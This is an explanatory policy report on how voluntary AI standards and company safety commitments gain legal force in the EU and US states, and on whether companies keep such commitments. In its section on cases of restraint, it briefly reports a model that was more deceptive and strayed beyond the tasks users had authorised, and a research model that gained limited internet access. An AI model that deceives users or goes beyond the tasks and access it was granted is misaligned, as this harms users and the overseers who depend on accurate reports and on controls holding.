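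Even the presumption for Article 17 may be disputed. When the European Commission renewed its request for standards in 2025, it tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. The European Parliament's briefing describes the presumption as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations", which would include Article 17. The difference will matter only if an authority challenges a provider that relies on EN 18286.

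When a law gives a private document legal effect, it also matters who writes the document and who can read it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest justified access to four of them, mostly on toy safety. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is reasonable because company experts help write standards that their employers can later rely on against a regulator.

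### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not do the same job

The Commission asked for a new quality management standard even though European standards bodies can adopt international ones and several large developers already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It explained that the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the system the Act requires.

According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the standards would tend to focus on the seller's risk of losing customers, and the Act on an applicant's risk of missing out on a job.

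The Joint Research Centre also wants standards for the Act to focus on products, from first design to monitoring after sale, whereas the international standards focus on organisations. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can certify a company after sampling its products, but the Act applies to every high-risk system the company sells.

Requirements must also be clear enough for someone to check. Documents that contain only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 in their current form, cannot support a presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre expects companies to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work, but it does not expect a standard to set one accuracy score for every system. The hiring company would still choose its maximum gap between men and women, but it would have to justify that number based on the risk to applicants, and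 an authority could disagree.

The contrast is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society. The Joint Research Centre accepts that some of the standard's clauses are relevant and that new standards could refer to them. But an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to reduce harm to a level the law would accept.

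ISO/IEC 42001 also has a more specific gap. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, and BSI (2026), the British certifier, points out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001 provides one. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if companies think they need several standards, but its point follows from the standards' purpose. ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for use anywhere in the world, so it would be strange for it to include a procedure from one EU statute.

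CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, using the ISO certificate to reassure customers and the European standard to deal with regulators. It worries that small suppliers will struggle to pay consultants and auditors. The EU has partly addressed this by letting all small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

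The shortage of standards has already affected the law. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

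The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Rejected job applicants must therefore wait 16 more months for the Act's protections, partly because technical committees finished their work late.

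Instead of moving the dates, the EU could have used Article 41 of the Act, which in some circumstances lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. These carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. Moving the dates was easier and gave companies more time to prepare, but it also means that delays in developing voluntary standards can postpone binding requirements.

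### The EU code for general-purpose AI

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most capable models.

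Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The more than 180 signatories reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.

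A provider can use the general-purpose code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may ask other providers for more information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, so it mainly gave up an easier way to prove that it meets them.

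These differences became more important on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A signatory's safety framework is now partly a document for the AI Office, which can ask for evidence and propose changes.

The code also covers who answers for risky decisions, one of the least clear parts of many company frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must describe the arrangement in their frameworks and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. This does not necessarily give any of those people a veto over a release, but it makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody was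 responsible for a decision.

### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own voluntary frameworks. Since January 2026, the law has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and risks from internal use. The law does not name the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and it does not require developers to adopt either. OpenAI's brief statement that both "inform" its approach may well satisfy the requirement on standards.

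The duty to comply is more demanding. If a company commits in its framework to a biological weapons test before every release and then skips one, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The company also must not make false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. But if the company wrote only that it "may" hire outside testers, it can choose not to without breaking the law.

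SB 53 therefore gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A company can also weaken a promise by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because a company can no longer quietly ignore a clear rule it has published.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than in its final form. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the final version closely resembles California's law.

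New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but the amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The prohibition was the more important provision because it would have let a court find a release unlawful even if the company's own framework allowed it.

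### The defence in Texas law

In Texas, following a voluntary framework can help a company avoid liability. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile. It can also substantially comply with another nationally or internationally recognised risk framework instead, which very probably includes ISO/IEC 42001.

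To use the defence, a company must have adopted the framework and found the violation itself, so adoption alone doesn't protect a company that learns of a violation from the attorney general. The law separately protects companies that find a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or state agency guidelines. It also gives a company 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue. These provisions encourage companies to look for their own mistakes.

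The meaning of "substantially complying" with the profile is less clear. NIST sets no threshold for compliance, so a court would have to decide whether a company that had carried out 120 of the more than 200 suggested actions had done enough, or whether the most important actions counted for more. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be simpler evidence, although its scope might not include the system at issue.

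The Texas law refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, so a federal agency can change the content of the Texas defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. This will happen if NIST removes references to misinformation from the profile.

Few companies may need the defence in practice, because Texas requires proof of intent to discriminate. So the gap between men and women in the ranking tool's results would not break this law on its own.

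### Colorado's repealed defence and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, gave the NIST and ISO/IEC texts a larger role. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company using AI for important decisions could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF.

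Colorado's act also contained an affirmative defence, which let a company avoid liability if it could prove both that it had found and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

No company ever used this defence. The legislature moved the act's start date from February to June 2026, and xAI sued to block the act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that the federal government joined the lawsuit. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state attorney general, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce the act while a replacement was pending. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1.

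Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed: the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the mandatory risk management programme and the affirmative defences. Losing the defences matters little because the duties are gone too. But the NIST and ISO/IEC texts have lost their main role in Colorado law, and companies there must look to older anti-discrimination laws for the rules on bias.

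The new law keeps the parts of the old one that give people information and a way to object. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The attorney general has until then to write rules explaining what "materially influence" means.

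After an unfavourable decision, the company using the tool must explain the decision and tell the person how to learn more about the tool and the data behind it. It must also offer meaningful human review on request, as Mondaq reports. These rights may be more useful to a rejected applicant than knowing that the employer has a risk management programme. However, they will not help an applicant who never suspects a problem, and they do not require the supplier to test its tool for bias before selling it.

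According to Holland & Knight (2026), the replacement also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools. An employer therefore can't use its contract with the software company to pass on responsibility for its own discrimination.

At least one other state, Montana, still refers to both texts. Its Right to Compute Act (2025) requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy that considers the NIST framework, ISO/IEC's AI standard or a similar document. Considering this guidance is a much weaker duty than complying with it.

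### Broken promises and deception law

A company can also face legal trouble over a voluntary document that no AI statute mentions. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. A company does not have to promise anything about its AI, but an important promise that is false can be unlawful.

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without supporting evidence that the software had no gender or racial bias. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable tests. A false claim to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be even easier for the FTC to challenge, since it has acted many times against companies that falsely claimed to belong to international privacy programmes.

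Certifiers can be liable too. In 2014, the privacy certifier TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of its clients.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. The process is slow, but the penalty can be far larger than those in the state AI laws.

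Deception law, like SB 53, is weak against vague statements. A regulator can disprove "we test every model before release" if it is false, but would struggle to disprove "our approach is informed by NIST", because that is true of almost any company whose staff have read the NIST document.

### Standards as evidence in court

Standards can also matter when someone sues for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, and a recognised standard is good evidence of those practices. A company that followed the NIST AI RMF could use its records to show that it had considered the risk. A claimant could also use the framework to show that a company had ignored well-known precautions.

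However, a company that follows common practice can still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Their owners had not equipped them with working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court found the boats unseaworthy because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that met every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 could lose for the same reason if a cheap and obvious safeguard would have prevented the harm.

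Company frameworks can also be evidence. If a team skipped a test that an internal rule required, a claimant would want to show that to the jury. But US courts generally do not treat breaking an internal rule as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards.

Discrimination claims follow different rules, and a management certificate does little to answer them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier of hiring software could face a discrimination claim as an agent of the employers that used it. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the highest group suggests possible discrimination. The ranking tool's rate for women was 43% of its rate for men, though the sample was small. Federal agencies have retreated from such cases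 since 2025, but job applicants can still sue.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Following a voluntary standard doesn't give the company a matching defence. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so a patient hurt by a faulty diagnostic system could claim under it, but an applicant who missed out on an interview could not.

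### Government contracts and bank supervision

Contracts may be the quickest way to make a voluntary standard binding, because the buyer needs no new law. US defence contracts, for example, require suppliers that handle sensitive information to follow a NIST cybersecurity publication, SP 800-171. The contractor MORSECORP reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. A consultant it had hired later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment.

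The same could happen with AI. If a contract required a supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or specific parts of the NIST AI RMF, a false report of compliance could cost the supplier much more than the contract was worth. A clause that only called for "alignment" would be harder to enforce. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying large language models to ask for each supplier's acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards. Suppliers then had to provide documents that companies had previously published voluntarily in order to win these contracts.

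Regulators supervise banks more closely than most companies, whether or not a statute mentions AI. Federal examiners now have a 16-component framework for reviewing how US banks use AI, including permitted uses, testing, suppliers and independent challenge. Its suggestions are illustrative, and a bank does not need to set a separate tolerance for AI risk. But if examiners find that a poorly controlled credit-scoring model threatens the bank's safety or breaks lending law, they can demand changes and, in serious cases, impose penalties. This gives the bank a strong reason to ask its software supplier for test results, and it may not accept a certificate alone.

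### Congress and the state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The power to block models goes further than SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, which usually let a company that follows its own framework release its model.

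The proposals differ considerably in other respects. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. It would let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

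None of the three would override stronger state laws, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

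If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks. The FTC could still act against deceptive promises, and government buyers could still enforce their contracts. But developers could then avoid most of the legal risk by publishing less, which SB 53 currently prevents.

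## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Most voluntary commitments on AI carry no penalty for breaking them, though California can already fine a large developer for violating its own published framework. Companies have usually kept commitments that were easy and clearly defined, such as publishing a document. They have been less reliable on promises that were vague or hard for outsiders to check, and several have withdrawn promises that became burdensome. Evidence from older industries, which is stronger than the evidence on AI, suggests that outside audits and penalties make companies more likely to keep their commitments.

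### The White House commitments of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, on subjects from red teaming to watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the others with the rest of the team.

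The average company scored 53%, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. They did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, but half of them got points automatically because they made no audio or visual models. The other eight companies averaged 84%.

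The scores on individual items varied even more:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
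| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The 53% average measures what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and some of the zeros, like IBM's on security, may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a broken promise. Most other studies of AI commitments have the same limitation because they also count undisclosed practices as absent.

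The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what protecting children involved. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and have companies report their progress, for example after six months.

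It is also unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. That is plausible, but nobody scored the companies before they signed.

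### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At or after the Seoul summit, 20 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to explain publicly why they change their approach, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

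The undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes 12 signatories with a framework and six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

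A 60% success rate is poor for a promise to publish one document, but the deadline probably had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework before the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting measures that a competitor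 has already written down.

Most of these low scores do not show broken promises, because the companies did not promise in Seoul to match the nuclear industry. One exception is their promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify. The team assessed only the documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

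### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct, with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades without setting fixed weights for the indicators.

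| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The grades measure safety practices in general, so a company can get a poor grade without having promised anything. A different panel might also have given higher grades, since the institute campaigns on AI risk and at least one reviewer leads a group that advocates regulation. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, including xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition. The institute could not check the answers it received.

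Some of the index's evidence does concern the difference between policy and conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. None of its competitors explained how their outside tests related to internal use, so scoring based on disclosure can make the most candid company look worst.

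Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Cases of restraint

Companies have nevertheless held back valuable models and training runs. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

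OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

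Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a release at a leading developer. The pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong. In each case OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume, and outsiders know the reasons mainly from the company.

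Anthropic kept a different kind of commitment under government pressure. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. ChinaTechNews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later put the president's order on hold.

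A company can keep a narrow commitment without being able to say what its model contributed to. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

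### Cases of retreat

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google cited global competition for AI leadership, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

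Google withdrew its pledge openly, and many people would accept its reason. But the pledge was most useful to outsiders for predicting what Google would do when military work became attractive, and that prediction was wrong.

Late documentation is a clearer breach. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to publish reports on all significant new models within scope. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI, which had signed only the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August, apparently without explaining the delay.

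OpenAI's reason is defensible, since the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones. Google's reason, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, is weaker because people were already using the model, and any company could avoid the commitments indefinitely by calling a product experimental.

Companies have also loosened their frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each from xAI and Google DeepMind:

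| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to outside red-team tests of its safeguards | "May" give outside red teams unredacted publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Refers to acceleration from "historical rates", with no number |
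| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Has no provision on competitors' risks | Can justify deployment if it adds little risk compared with competitors |

Google DeepMind's new version also covered additional risks, such as harmful manipulation, so it was not weaker in every respect. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for the looser wording, although both had promised in Seoul to give reasons for such changes. The revisions may have corrected earlier mistakes, so the lack of a clear explanation is harder to defend than the changes.

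Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One of the index's reviewers replied that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but every competitor can make the same argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause under the right conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that these conditions include simultaneous and verifiable action by other leading companies, and that nobody has defined what would trigger the pause or who would judge it. These pledges therefore do not constrain any company now.

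### The Paris Call and the White House accord

Companies continued to make new promises in autumn 2026. On 9 November, several governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The published lists of signatories differ. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

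The declaration's firmest promise is that developers will have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Developers promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without changing anything. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents.

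The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common risk limits, so researchers doing a study like the one by Wang and colleagues would again have to decide for themselves what counted as fulfilment. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak to be effective.

A separate accord with the Trump administration is easier to check. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in September to a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The plan had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies accepted some dates in early December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI.

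By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. As with the Seoul frameworks, the companies could meet every deadline and still differ greatly in what they have agreed to do.

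### Selection and treatment in older voluntary schemes

Other industries have run voluntary schemes for decades, giving researchers enough data to study whether joining one changes a company's behaviour. The main difficulty is separating the effect of joining from the tendency of better companies to join.

Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year for every 100 workers and other factories have five. If the certified factories already had only three before they applied, certification has prevented no injuries. The certificate would still help a customer who wants a safe supplier, but a government deciding whether to rely on certification instead of regulation needs to know whether certification itself reduces injuries.

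The best-known failure is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to sign the code, but in its early years the association relied on companies' own reports and expelled nobody for ignoring it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They compared the toxic emissions that US law requires plants to report, adjusting for size and type of production. Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The likely explanation is that poor performers could benefit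 from the program's reputation without paying for improvements.

A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), supports this result. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. A companion study by the same researchers, though, found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion does great harm to the company itself, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

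The results for ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a management system but doesn't limit the harm a company may cause. Outside auditors check the system, but companies don't have to publish the findings. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords*, their paper from the same year, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others did.

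Potoski and Prakash tried to remove selection bias by first modelling which facilities would seek a certificate, and by controlling for each facility's past emissions and violations. This is reasonable, but it cannot rule out an unmeasured difference, such as a new manager who wanted the certificate and intended to clean up the plant anyway.

*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Customers could therefore use a certificate as a sign of a safer workplace.

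### What audits and penalties change

Responsible Care differed from the two ISO-style schemes in more than one way, so comparing them does not prove that auditing caused the better results, though other research makes that explanation more likely. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four US trade association programmes and found that such schemes tend to attract heavier polluters unless they can punish members that break the rules. The US chemical association later added outside certification to Responsible Care.

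The auditor's incentives also matter. In Gujarat, India, the law required certain plants to pay for pollution audits, and each plant chose its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

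The experiment is strong evidence because it assigned plants to the new system at random, which removes the selection problem. It shows that an audit can be almost useless when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. But Gujarat already had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could close a plant, so the result is about making audits honest when they are backed by law.

### How far these results apply to AI

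The 2023 White House commitments and the Paris Call most resemble the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program, since neither has outside audits or a penalty for noncompliance. The chemical industry's experience is a good reason to doubt that signatures alone will change much. That doubt may be too pessimistic about the best-known developers, because a scandal at OpenAI or Google damages that company's own brand, whereas few consumers could name the company behind a chemical leak. Less prominent signatories have less to lose, and several of those that never published a Seoul framework are little known to the public.

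ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 are closer to ISO/IEC 42001. Their results suggest that certification could modestly reduce routine AI failures, such as biased rankings that a planned test would have caught. But factories were trying to reduce familiar harms by known methods, and they faced pollution and safety inspectors whether or not they were certified. AI developers have fewer established methods and, in most places, fewer inspectors.

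The results apply least to catastrophic risks. Injuries happen often enough for a company to count and learn from them. A developer could reduce its everyday incidents by a fifth without changing the chance that one of its models helps someone carry out a biological attack.

The lesson from Gujarat applies quite directly here, because companies choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and under the December accord with the White House, each developer also hires its own auditor. METR's unpaid work at Anthropic avoids the problem of fees, but Anthropic still chose METR. Gujarat's system of paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would be easy to copy for ordinary certification, but harder for frontier models, because only a few organisations have the skills to evaluate them.

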